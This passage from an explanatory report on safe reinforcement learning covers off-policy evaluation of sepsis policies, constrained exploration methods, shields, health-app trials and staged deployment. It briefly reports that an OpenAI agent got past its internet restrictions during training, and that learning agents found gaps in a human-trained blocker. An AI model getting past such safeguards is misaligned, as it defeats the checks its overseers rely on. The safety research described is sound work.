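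A learner that practises on typical patients may do well with most people and badly with unusual ones. It may also never encounter the few users it could harm most, such as the 2% who were vulnerable to manipulation in the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues.

### Why human reactions are the hardest part

Blood sugar is a good subject for simulation because researchers can measure how the body processes a meal, then check their predictions against frequent sensor readings. The body also responds to a dose of insulin in the same way whoever or whatever chose it, just as light hitting a car's camera behaves the same whoever or whatever is driving. In such fields, engineers can find an error in the simulation, correct it and expect the correction to hold for the next policy.

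People respond to what they believe about the system as well as to what it does. Koko's co-founder said that its AI-assisted messages stopped working once people learned how they were written. A simulator fitted to the early, high ratings would have missed that change. Similarly, pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop may start to walk in front of them, and recordings from before such cars existed can't show how often this would happen. Even the diabetes simulator has this weakness, because engineers specify the meals, so it won't predict whether patients eat more freely because they trust the pump.

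In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected training to move into the real world because interactions between people and AI are hard to simulate. That has happened at Cursor, which learns from its users every few hours. Waymo and the psychiatry researchers have instead put more effort into simulation. The choice depends partly on how much harm a mistake can do, since a bad turn by a car or a missed suicide risk can kill someone, while a bad code suggestion wastes a moment.

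An imperfect simulator can still protect people. The virtual psychiatric patients were good enough to produce a better interviewer, and developers can reject a policy that fails even with cooperative virtual users before it reaches anyone. Human actors can then catch some of the remaining faults, as the psychiatrists did. But neither method can establish how often a new policy will harm the people it is meant for. That requires evidence from real people, and the safest source is records of decisions that others have already made.

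## Can a system learn from past records instead?

A hospital that wants a better dosing policy already has records of thousands of doses its doctors chose, along with the results. A system can learn offline from these records without experimenting on patients, but each record shows only what happened after the doctor's choice, and a new policy would often have chosen differently. To judge the new policy, the hospital has to estimate what would have happened if that policy had chosen the doses. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, which *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) defines as evaluating a policy with experience collected under a different one.

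These estimates can expose bad policies and suggest ones worth testing. They are much weaker evidence that a new policy will help patients, as shown by the long effort to learn a treatment for sepsis from hospital records.

### Reweighting the doctors' choices

Suppose doctors gave each of 1,000 patients either a low or a high dose of a drug, and the hospital wants to know how well giving everyone the high dose would have worked.

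| Patients | Got the high dose | Did well on it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with weak kidneys | 50 | 20 |
| 500 with healthy kidneys | 250 | 200 |

Of the 300 patients who got the high dose, 220 did well, or 73%. That is too optimistic a forecast for everyone, because doctors gave the high dose mostly to patients with healthy kidneys, who did better on it. The standard correction, importance sampling, gives more weight to choices that doctors rarely made. Only one in ten patients with weak kidneys got the high dose, so each of them counts ten times. Half of the patients with healthy kidneys got it, so each of them counts twice. The estimate is then

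(20 × 10 + 200 × 2) / 1,000 = 60%

The general formula, as given by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, is

V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

where V is the estimated average reward under the new policy, N is the number of patients, and R is each patient's reward. The weight w is a product with one factor for each decision in the patient's treatment:

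w = ∏ π_e(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

Here a is the action the doctor took in situation s, π_e is the chance that the new policy would take it, and π_b is the chance that doctors would. For a patient who got the low dose in the example, π_e is 0, so her record gets a weight of 0.

### How quickly the records run out

In intensive care, doctors make a new decision every few hours, but the most important result, survival, is known only at the end. If the new policy always picks one action in a given situation, a patient's record counts toward estimating its survival rate only when the doctor did what the policy would have done at every step. Suppose each patient's treatment involves ten decisions and doctors choose the policy's action half the time. The chance that all ten match is (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024, so 17,000 records leave about 17 usable ones. If 12 of those 17 patients survived, the estimated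 survival rate would be 71%, with a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way.

Each matching record counts 1,024 times, so chance can also produce impossible estimates. If 22 records happened to match and all 22 patients survived, the formula would give a survival rate of 133%. Many researchers therefore divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%, but it introduces some bias and doesn't add matching records.

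Real data can have just as few relevant cases. Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from hospital records and tried to evaluate it on 3,855 other patients. On average, only 25 of them had received the recommended treatment throughout. Those patients also had unusually short stays, about 15 hours compared with an average of 52. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often did matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

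### What the doctor saw and the record left out

Importance sampling corrected the dosing estimate only because the records included kidney function. Without that information, the hospital would know only that 30% of patients got the high dose. Each high-dose patient's record would count 3.33 times, and the estimate would be 73% again. Suppose the low dose works for 64% of patients, regardless of kidney function. The high dose would then look nine percentage points better than the low dose, although giving it to everyone would be four points worse.

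A confounder is a factor that affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's result, and a hidden confounder is one missing from the data. Doctors often act on signs that nobody writes down, such as a patient's colour or a relative's remark that she isn't herself. Sicker patients tend to get more treatment and to die more often, so a useful treatment can look harmful if the records don't fully show how sick each patient was. Adding more records doesn't solve this, because with a million patients the dosing estimate would be more precise but still 73%.

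A randomised trial avoids confounding because it assigns treatments at random. According to Gottesman and colleagues, no statistical test can confirm that past records include every confounder. Researchers have to ask doctors what guides their decisions and then check whether the records contain that information.

### Treatments that doctors rarely gave

An offline learner can also favour a treatment because the records contain almost no data on it. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The algorithm had almost no data on minimal treatment for these patients, so it rated that option above treatments with known poor results.

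The usual remedy is pessimism, which means penalising actions that have little support in the records. One simple version scores each action near the bottom of its margin of error:

score = p − 2 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of the n patients on that treatment who did well. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients did well on a medium dose and four of five did well on a high dose. The high dose has the better average, 80% compared with 70%, but it scores only 44% while the medium dose scores 67%. The system therefore picks the medium dose.

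The UCB1 rule, described earlier for learning on live patients, instead adds a bonus to actions with few results. The bonus makes sense in live learning because trying an overrated treatment soon produces results that correct the mistake. An offline learner gets no correction until somebody uses its policy on patients.

A pessimistic system avoids treatments that appear rarely in the records. Patients can then miss a better treatment, as they can when a system learns caution in a simulator. Pessimism also doesn't protect against hidden confounding, because a treatment's average outcome can be biased even when it comes from thousands of patients.

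### The AI Clinician

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors often treat it with fluids through a vein and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give and when, so the records show different choices for similar patients, which makes sepsis attractive for offline learning.

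The best-known attempt is the "AI Clinician", which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They trained it on records of 17,083 intensive care stays at a teaching hospital in Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and used 48 measurements to sort the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 states. The possible actions were the 25 combinations of five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor. They used the records to estimate how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

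They also left out actions that doctors had rarely taken in a given state, a blunter form of pessimism than the penalty above. Even so, in nearly a third of the 750 states, at most 5% of patients had received the recommended action.

The team built 500 versions and kept the one with the best cautious estimate of its score. Choosing a version this way can inflate its score, as can happen with policies chosen in a simulator, so the team tested it on 79,073 stays at 128 other hospitals. It scored 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received. Deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give doses close to its recommendations. Imperial College announced the findings under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* (Wighton).

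With a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, a score of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die. About 16% of the patients in the test data had died in hospital, so if the estimate was right, the policy would have at least halved deaths. Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed for more than a decade. The policy may be that much better, but a flaw in the scoring could also produce such a high score.

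### Objections to the score

In most of the 500 versions, a policy of never giving either treatment outscored the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, drew attention to this result and argued that something must be wrong with the model or the scoring. Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had seen the same thing in data from the same hospital a few months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. Importance sampling scores a no-treatment policy using only the patients who got no treatment, and those patients were less ill to begin with.

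The developers gave the same explanation in their reply to Jeter's team, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They added that if this bias explained the AI Clinician's own score, the system would have recommended no drugs for most patients, but it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to do nothing. But their explanation also implies that the scoring method can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors' decisions, so a high score alone cannot show that a policy is safe.

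Jeter and colleagues described a related bias. When a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it hardly counts against the system if the system would have acted differently, because the method gives that record almost no weight. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method also ignores cases where the doctor was wrong and the system was right. That is true, but it means the method provides little evidence about the cases where the two disagree, which are the ones that would show whether the system is better.

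The finding that deaths were lowest when doctors gave the recommended doses is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their own learned policy, for a policy that picked treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. In all three graphs, deaths were lowest where the doses matched. Most recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses that doctors gave, so the patients with big mismatches were mainly those sick enough to need a lot of treatment. The AI Clinician's developers also acknowledged that their own graph averaged each patient's differences, so a patient who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less would count as a perfect match.

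Small technical choices can change the policy a system learns. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups five times, changing only the random starting point, and the policies from the later runs matched the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. A doctor would have little reason to follow advice that depends so much on how a computer happened to group the patients.

The four-hour blocks can also hide why a drug was given. Within a single block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor. The block's average may then show normal pressure alongside the drug, and the system could learn to give vasopressors to people who don't need them. The developers agreed that four hours was coarse.

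The developers have the stronger argument on two points. Jeter and colleagues wanted a reward for keeping blood pressure normal, but trials have shown that improving short-term measures can worsen long-term survival, as happened with the heart-rhythm drugs. Jeter's team also trained their own version, which left one patient untreated through hours of low blood pressure. That version used a different model, one-hour time blocks and only 5,366 patients, so its result is weak evidence about the original.

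The developers also said the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment. Later studies showed clinicians its advice without using it to treat patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) used an interactive tool. Such studies can measure how clinicians respond to the advice, but not whether following it keeps patients alive.

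A randomised trial called ARISE FLUIDS has since tested a fixed strategy of less fluid and earlier vasopressors, which the AI Clinician also tended to recommend. The trial assigned 1,000 patients at 51 sites, according to Broome Docs' *ARISE-FLUIDS has … Arisen*. MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors* reports similar survival at 90 days in both groups, although fewer patients given less fluid had fluid on the lungs (0.6% compared with 5.0%). The trial could have missed a difference in survival of a few percentage points, and a policy that adjusts doses to each patient might do better than a fixed one. But the results do not support the idea that the AI Clinician's general approach would halve deaths.

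### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined the narrower question of when doctors should add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Each hour, the system decided only whether to start the drug. The researchers trained it on records from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it mainly on records from 10,217 patients at 227 others. Its reward combined survival with short-term measures such as blood pressure.

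The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. When doctors' choices agreed with the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower. If the rule caused that difference, it would cut a death rate of 40% to roughly 35%. Three simpler rules, such as starting the drug whenever blood lactate passed a fixed level, did worse than the doctors.

Hidden confounding could explain the result, however. The data did not show where a patient's infection was or how soon doctors brought it under control, and staff who start vasopressin promptly may also treat the infection sooner. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to account for the whole effect. Early control of the infection could be enough if it was 46% more common among patients whose treatment followed the rule, and if patients who did not get it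 were 46% more likely to die. Nobody knows the real figures, but a factor of that size is plausible in intensive care.

The link with lower mortality also depended on the set-up. It was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour blocks, weighted every part of the reward equally, or put slightly less weight on later results. But the study passed two checks for spurious patterns. In one, agreement with the rule did not predict whether patients died in odd-numbered or even-numbered blocks of time, an outcome that agreement had no reason to affect.

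Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis had found no significant reduction in deaths, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, but they did not test this rule, so they don't refute it. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

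The researchers used only existing records and said that randomised trials should come before any use at the bedside. Other reports have overstated the evidence. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, wrongly calls the work a "prospective validation study" in real intensive care units.

### Has a learned policy been through a randomised trial?

As of November 2026, there is no known randomised trial of a sepsis policy learned from records. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, found that most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment still came from studies of past cases. The vasopressin team plans to use its model in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

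In 2023, Wang and colleagues used a system trained on hospital records to help set insulin doses for 16 patients with type 2 diabetes. The patients' average blood sugar fell, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the system did better than doctors would have.

Learned policies have been tested in randomised trials where mistakes do less harm. In the REINFORCE trial, published in 2024, Lauffenburger and colleagues assigned 60 people with diabetes to either text messages chosen by reinforcement learning or no messages. Medication adherence was about 14 percentage points higher in the group that got messages, but it is unclear how much of the benefit came from learning and how much from getting any reminder at all. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger trial of a system that encourages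 people to exercise. These trials show that such policies can be tested fairly, but a badly chosen message is far less dangerous than the wrong dose of a vasopressor.

### Choosing what to test on patients

Gottesman and colleagues compare ignoring medical records to telling a doctor to learn only from her own patients and never from colleagues. They think records can help identify which of doctors' current decisions work best, and which small changes are worth exploring.

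Records are most useful for rejecting policies. If many patients received roughly the treatment a policy recommends, and they did worse than other patients by more than any likely confounder could explain, a hospital can reject the policy without trying it on anyone. Doctors can catch other failures by reading the recommendations. Gottesman's team noticed that a system which could decide only when to put patients on a ventilator recommended ventilation too often, because it had no other treatment to offer patients who needed more care. The problem disappeared when they gave it more treatments to choose from.

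These checks work only if researchers do them carefully. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn that earlier studies often used methods that could overfit a policy to its training data and misjudge its quality. Researchers should at least report how many patients received treatment that matched the policy, since a database of thousands may contain only 25.

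If a policy holds up, records can help doctors decide whether a trial is worthwhile and how large it should be. If the vasopressin rule really lowers the death rate from 40% to 35%, a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A review board could probably approve such a trial, because the rule mostly changes the timing of a drug that doctors already use. A hospital could first run the system in shadow mode, but that would show only what the system recommends for current patients, not how they would fare if doctors followed its recommendations.

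Records are much less useful when a system proposes a treatment that no doctor has tried. A system designed to be pessimistic about treatments missing from the records would rule it out, and without that pessimism, the estimated benefit would be a guess. Somebody would have to try the treatment on a patient to find out whether it works.

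## Can a system explore on people within safe limits?

Designers can limit what a learning system may do before anybody tries a new treatment. They can cap the average harm, cap the total loss compared with current practice, allow only actions close to ones known to be safe, or block forbidden actions one by one. Each method requires the designers to know something before the first trial. Researchers have run learning algorithms on people in health trials, though mostly to choose between mild messages.

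### Capping the average harm

In constrained learning, the system has a cost to keep down as well as a reward to increase. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form, which in its simplest version is

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ ε

where π is the policy, J_r is its average total reward, J_c is its average total cost and ε is the limit.

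Suppose a hospital allows at most two bleeds per 100 patients. A low dose works for 60% of patients and makes 1% bleed, while a high dose works for 80% and makes 5% bleed. The best policy within the limit gives a random quarter of patients the high dose and the rest the low dose, so treatment works for 65% of patients and makes 2% bleed.

The system still has to find that policy. A common method is to maximise reward − λ × cost, and raise λ whenever the cost is over the limit. The high dose raises the success rate by 20 percentage points and the bleeding rate by 4, so the system prefers it until λ reaches 5. If λ starts at 0 and rises by 1 after every 100 patients, the first 500 patients all get the high dose. About 25 of them bleed, which is 15 more than the limit would have allowed, even if the final policy respects the limit.

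The definition of safe learning that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez build on requires limits to hold "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can qualify even if it breaks its limit throughout training, as long as it respects the limit afterwards. That is acceptable in a simulator. Ray and colleagues proposed constrained learning as the standard way to state the problem of safe exploration, and compared several such algorithms in Safety Gym, which uses simulated robots. In *SafeVLA* (2025), Zhang and colleagues applied constrained learning to a model that controls a household robot from camera images and written instructions. The robot behaved more safely after training, but that training took place in simulated homes.

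The kind of limit also matters. A limit of 2% on the average bleeding rate allows 20% of patients to bleed in a group that makes up 10% of the total, as long as nobody else does. Designers can instead limit the probability that total harm exceeds some threshold, or set a limit for each action. A computer can check some of these limits directly, such as a maximum dose. Others, such as never giving a patient a dose that will make her bleed, require predictions that the system may have to learn from patients who bled.

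### Capping the loss compared with current practice

Wu, Shariff, Lattimore and Szepesvári proposed a limit that applies from the first patient onwards, in *Conservative Bandits* (2016). The system has to keep its expected total reward above a fixed share of what current practice would have earned:

expected successes after t people ≥ (1 − α) × p × t

where p is the success rate of current practice and α is the allowance. If current practice works for 60% of people and the allowance is 5%, then over 1,000 people the system may lose at most 30 of the 600 expected successes.

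The system uses an ordinary exploration rule to select a treatment for each patient, then calculates the worst plausible total from giving that treatment. If that total stays above the floor, the patient gets the selected treatment. Otherwise, she gets the current one.

At the start, a new treatment might fail every time, so trying it once could lose 0.6 of a success. Each patient adds only 0.03 to the allowance. The system therefore has to give 19 people the usual treatment before it can try the new one on the twentieth, and it can try the new one on only one person in 20 until the results raise its lowest plausible estimate of the success rate. Once it is confident that the new treatment works at least 40% of the time, each use loses at most 0.2 of a success. Above 57%, using the new treatment no longer reduces the allowance.

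This guarantee protects patients much better than a limit that holds only at the end, but it limits total losses without protecting any individual. If "success" means survival, the allowance is 30 deaths, or 30,000 for a million patients, though a good algorithm may stay far below these maximums. The losses can also fall on one group. If all 30 fell on 100 patients with weak kidneys, their success rate could drop from 60% to 30% without breaking the limit.

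The hospital also has to know how well current practice works, or estimate it as it goes. If old records show a 60% success rate but care has since improved to 70%, a floor based on those records allows a loss of 130 successes instead of 30. The Harvard ECMO team also underestimated current care because it relied on past records.

### Working outwards from safe actions

A third method, SafeOpt, tries only actions whose worst plausible result is acceptable. Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). It starts from a few actions that people already know to be safe and uses the results to estimate which similar actions are safe too. For doses, the rule allows a new dose x′ if, for some dose x that is already allowed,

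l(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h

Here l(x) is the lowest plausible safety score at dose x, h is the lowest acceptable score, and L is the most the score can change per milligram.

Suppose a blood test gives a safety score that must not fall below 50, and the score cannot change by more than 10 points per milligram of a drug. Doctors know that 5 milligrams gives a score of at least 80. The system may then go up to 8 milligrams, because the score there can't be below 50. If the score at 8 milligrams turns out to be at least 65, the system may go up to 9.5. If the score at 9.5 is at least 52, it may go up only to 9.7. The steps get smaller as the score approaches the limit. Within the allowed range, the system chooses among doses that might be the best or might extend the range, and favours those it is least certain about.

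The method works well on machines. In 2016, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used it to tune the controls of a real quadrotor in flight, where a bad setting could have caused a crash.

Its guarantee fails if L is set too low. If the score can fall by 30 points per milligram, the step from 5 to 8 milligrams could take a patient's score from 80 to zero. The daily dose of BIA 10-2474 that harmed volunteers was half the largest single dose that others had tolerated, so a system that used only the size of each dose would have classified it as well within the safe range.

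SafeOpt also needs a measurement that gets worse before the patient is harmed. Blood pressure or a clotting test may give this warning, but death records can't because they only register harm after it has happened. If a better dose lies beyond a dangerous range, the method will never reach it because it can't test the doses in between.

### Blocking forbidden actions

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the system carries it out. Alshiekh and colleagues described how to build one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Designers write a safety rule and a simplified model of how the world responds. A computer then works out which actions leave the system able to keep obeying the rule, and the shield blocks the rest.

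The shield has to look ahead because an action can be harmless in itself and still leave no safe way out. A car that must never hit a wall needs enough room to stop:

v² / (2b) ≤ d

where v is its speed, b is its braking power and d is the distance to the wall. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres. A shield would stop it from reaching that speed 24 metres from the wall, although it hasn't hit anything yet.

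This protects people during and after learning, provided that the rule covers every serious danger and the model predicts braking accurately. If the model overestimated the brakes on an icy road, some dangerous actions would not be blocked.

When nobody can write a rule to block dangerous actions, a person can watch the system and block them. Saunders, Sastry, Stuhlmüller and Evans tested this in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched a learning agent play Atari video games for about four hours and stepped in before specified catastrophes. The researchers then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions and take over. Together, the person and the program prevented all of the simple catastrophes and many of the more complex ones, but in the complex cases the agent found situations in which the program failed to block it.

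They also estimated how much human labour the method would need elsewhere. In simplified form, it is

labour = seconds per decision × examples needed ÷ share of decisions that are dangerous

The rarer the danger, the more harmless decisions the watcher has to sit through to collect the examples the imitator needs. Suppose the watcher spends one second on each decision and the imitator needs 100 examples of danger. Collecting them takes a little over four hours if one decision in 150 is dangerous, but about 14 years of full-time work if one in a million is. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version would not scale to harder environments. The theoretical guarantees for agents that learn from a mentor also depend on the mentor being available to ask.

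Shields have since become a practical tool for language-model agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules that a program checks before an agent runs code or moves a robot. The rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write code, but some got through. OpenAI's internet restrictions were also a kind of shield, and one of its agents got past them during training on 20 September 2026.

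### Reminders to walk and to brush

Several research teams have let algorithms learn from people in approved health trials. The trials below all used Thompson sampling or closely related methods.

| Trial | People | Length | What the algorithm chose | What it was rewarded for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps | 91 | 90 days | Whether to suggest a walk, five times a day | Steps in the next 30 minutes |
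| Oralytics | 79 | 70 days | Whether to send a brushing prompt, twice a day | Better brushing, minus a penalty for too many prompts |
| MiWaves | 122 | 30 days | Whether to send a message about cannabis use, twice a day | Engagement with the app and its messages |
| Mental health texts | 1,100 | 8 weeks | What some of the messages contained | Ratings and clicks on links |

Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) explain in *Personalized HeartSteps* how they prepared the first of these algorithms. In an earlier study, 37 healthy but inactive adults used the app for 42 days and received suggestions at random. The team used the results to build a simulator and give the algorithm a reasonable starting point, then used the algorithm with people who had mildly raised blood pressure.

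The earlier study had shown that suggestions worked less well the longer people stayed in it. An algorithm that maximised only the next half-hour of walking would therefore send too many. Liao and colleagues added a running total of recent messages, which they called the dosage:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has just sent a message

A message counts half as much toward the dosage after about 14 decision times, or a little under three days. The higher the dosage, the greater the expected benefit must be before the algorithm sends another message. A simple shield stops the app from sending anything when sensor data suggest that the person may be driving, since a walking suggestion could be dangerous then.

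The usual harm from exploration in the HeartSteps app is annoyance. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) says the app cannot explore freely because too many messages burden people, who may stop noticing them or give up on the app. The users, technology and messages also changed across its four deployments, so lessons from one group may not apply to the next.

Oralytics prompted patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a review board approved the trial and that the team registered the algorithm in advance. The algorithm learned from everyone's results together and updated its policy once a week. The team pooled the results because 140 decisions per person are too few to learn a separate policy for each. In a simulation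 built from the trial's data, pooling improved average brushing by only about a third of a second, so people gave up little without their own policy.

### When the algorithms failed

The Oralytics team planned for breakdowns before the trial began, as described in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024). Staff checked every day that the number of prompts each person got was within set limits, and software emailed the engineers when it detected a fault. Faults that could harm a participant's experience or ruin the data needed an immediate response, while those that only stopped the algorithm from learning could wait a little longer.

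Every morning, the system prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of each person's 70 days. If the phone couldn't get a new schedule, it used the last one it had. If the system couldn't make a schedule at all, each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent. The algorithm stored faulty data but did not learn from it.

The team needed all three fallbacks. The learning service went down twice, affecting 23 people the first time and 24 the second, and their phones kept using the stored schedules. Another time, a different part of the system didn't wait long enough for the schedules and sent some people blank ones. Staff noticed that few prompts were due, and engineers fixed the fault on the next business day. The software also saved data from seven participants incorrectly, so the team couldn't use it.

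MiWaves, a trial for people aged 18 to 25 who regularly used cannabis, had a more worrying fault. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, report that staff removed some fraudulent participants on the first day without updating the algorithm's list of participants, so one person received the decision meant for another. Engineers fixed this within a day. The trial's computer also ran short of memory twice, which crashed the algorithm, and the team then added a low-memory warning.

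Neither trial detected a case in which the algorithm itself chose an unreasonable number of messages. The failures came from the software around it, and none of the four methods for safe exploration would have prevented them. Even when an algorithm chooses a safe dose for one patient, the software could still cause harm by giving it to another.

### Did the algorithms learn anything useful?

An algorithm that acts partly at random can seem to have learned something when its results are due to chance. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe a HeartSteps user for whom the algorithm kept predicting that suggestions would help. It might have learned this user's habits, or a few early results might have raised its estimate by chance. To tell the difference, the researchers rerun the algorithm many times on simulated users without such a pattern and check how often similar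 predictions still appear.

The Oralytics team applied this test to its own results. The algorithm really had learned that an evening prompt helped people who had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that a morning prompt did not help people who already brushed well, had received several prompts and had used the app. A third pattern, in how morning prompts affected people who brushed badly, looked just as convincing on a graph but was probably due to chance.

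That shows the algorithm learned, but not that its users' teeth got cleaner. Trella and colleagues left the main analysis for later. The trial's registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, gives its primary aim as finding out whether a prompt improves brushing. Everyone in the trial used the learning system, so there was no comparison group without it. A follow-up trial, which should include one, is due to randomise 230 people and finish in September 2027, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*.

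The evidence is better for text messages that encourage people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to walk more. Aguilera, Arevalo Avalos and colleagues compared messages chosen by a learning algorithm with messages chosen at random and with a control group that got only a weekly question about mood. Daily steps rose by 19% with the algorithm, 1.6% with random messages and 3.9% in the control group. The random-message group, which the REINFORCE trial lacked, helps to show how much the learning added. The trial had 168 people across three groups, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

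In a trial of 368 adults with prediabetes, an app that uses reinforcement learning did about as well as programmes led by human coaches, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching in Landmark Trial*. The result supports the app as a whole, but a similar app with fixed messages might have matched the coaches too.

### Experiments on people seeking mental health support

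The mental health texts came closer to a high-stakes setting. For *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,100 people through the website of Mental Health America, a large non-profit. The system made small choices about the messages, such as whether to include a link or a reason for trying an exercise. It made each choice by either Thompson sampling or an even random split, so the researchers could compare the two.

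In the experiment with links, messages chosen by Thompson sampling scored about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those chosen at random scored about 0.68. More frequent use of links explains very little of this difference. Links appeared in 57% of the rated messages chosen by Thompson sampling and 50% of those chosen at random. Since a link raised the score by about 0.08, seven more links per 100 messages would raise the average by less than 0.01. The rest of the difference may have come from matching links to the right people, or from chance and differences in who replied.

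Users rated fewer than 10% of the messages, and nearly four in five users never rated any. The algorithm therefore learned from a minority of users and applied what it learned to everyone. A person whose depression got worse might stop rating messages, and the algorithm would then never receive the bad result.

The researchers kept the most dangerous decisions away from the learning system. They told users at the start that the service was not for crises and gave them contacts for round-the-clock human help. If someone wrote about suicide, fixed keyword rules immediately triggered a message with sources of support. This was sensible, because nobody needs an experiment to decide whether a suicidal person should get a crisis number. Keywords will still miss people who describe their distress in other words or don't mention it.

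### Moving from messages to drugs and crisis support

These trials provide little evidence about how well safety limits work, because even an algorithm with no limits could have done little harm by sending a reminder to brush. Even if none of the 201 people in Oralytics and MiWaves suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three, which would be alarming for a drug.

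Much of the preparation would carry over to a dosing trial, which could also register its algorithm, restrict it to a short list of actions, update it on a fixed schedule, record every decision and rehearse the response to software failures. Trella and colleagues note that when actions can have side effects, as drugs do, the patient's current condition has to limit the algorithm's options. The blood-thinner system could use a shield to block any dose increase after a sign of bleeding, and a rule like SafeOpt's to govern small changes within the remaining range.

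Oralytics's fallbacks would not be safe for drug dosing. A coin toss is a safe backup in Oralytics because sending a prompt and not sending one are both harmless, but it would be a reckless way to choose a dose. Repeating the last dose may be no better if the patient has since started to bleed, so the system would need to alert a doctor and have one available. Repairs would also have to be faster. An Oralytics user misses a few reminders if a fault lasts until the next business day, but a diabetic whose insulin pump fails for that long could die.

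HeartSteps and Oralytics also kept the probability of each action away from 0 and 1, so that the algorithm never stopped exploring and researchers could analyse the results afterwards. In a drug trial, a minimum probability for each dose would have the same drawback as a fixed rate of random doses, so the trial would need a rule for when to stop exploring.

In crisis support, doing nothing is not a safe option. An algorithm that learns when to send walking suggestions can stay silent half the time with little risk, but silence could be the most dangerous thing to try on someone who is thinking about suicide. The MiWaves reward would also be a poor guide, since a person in greater distress might use the app more. A system could still learn which wording of an offer of help people prefer, as long as every version contains the offer and a human follows up with anyone who doesn't reply.

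## How does staged deployment work, and what does it miss?

Safety limits only cover dangers that the designers thought of, and other dangers often appear once people start using a system. Developers therefore tend to release a system in stages, first to a few people or with few powers, and check the results before each expansion. This reduces the number of people an unexpected fault can hurt. But a rare harm can easily fail to occur in a small group, and even a test on a huge group can miss harm that appears late or affects people outside the group.

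### From shadow mode to general use

A hospital could introduce the blood-thinner system in four stages:

| Stage | What staff measure | Who could approve the next stage | How to withdraw the system |
|---|---|---|---|
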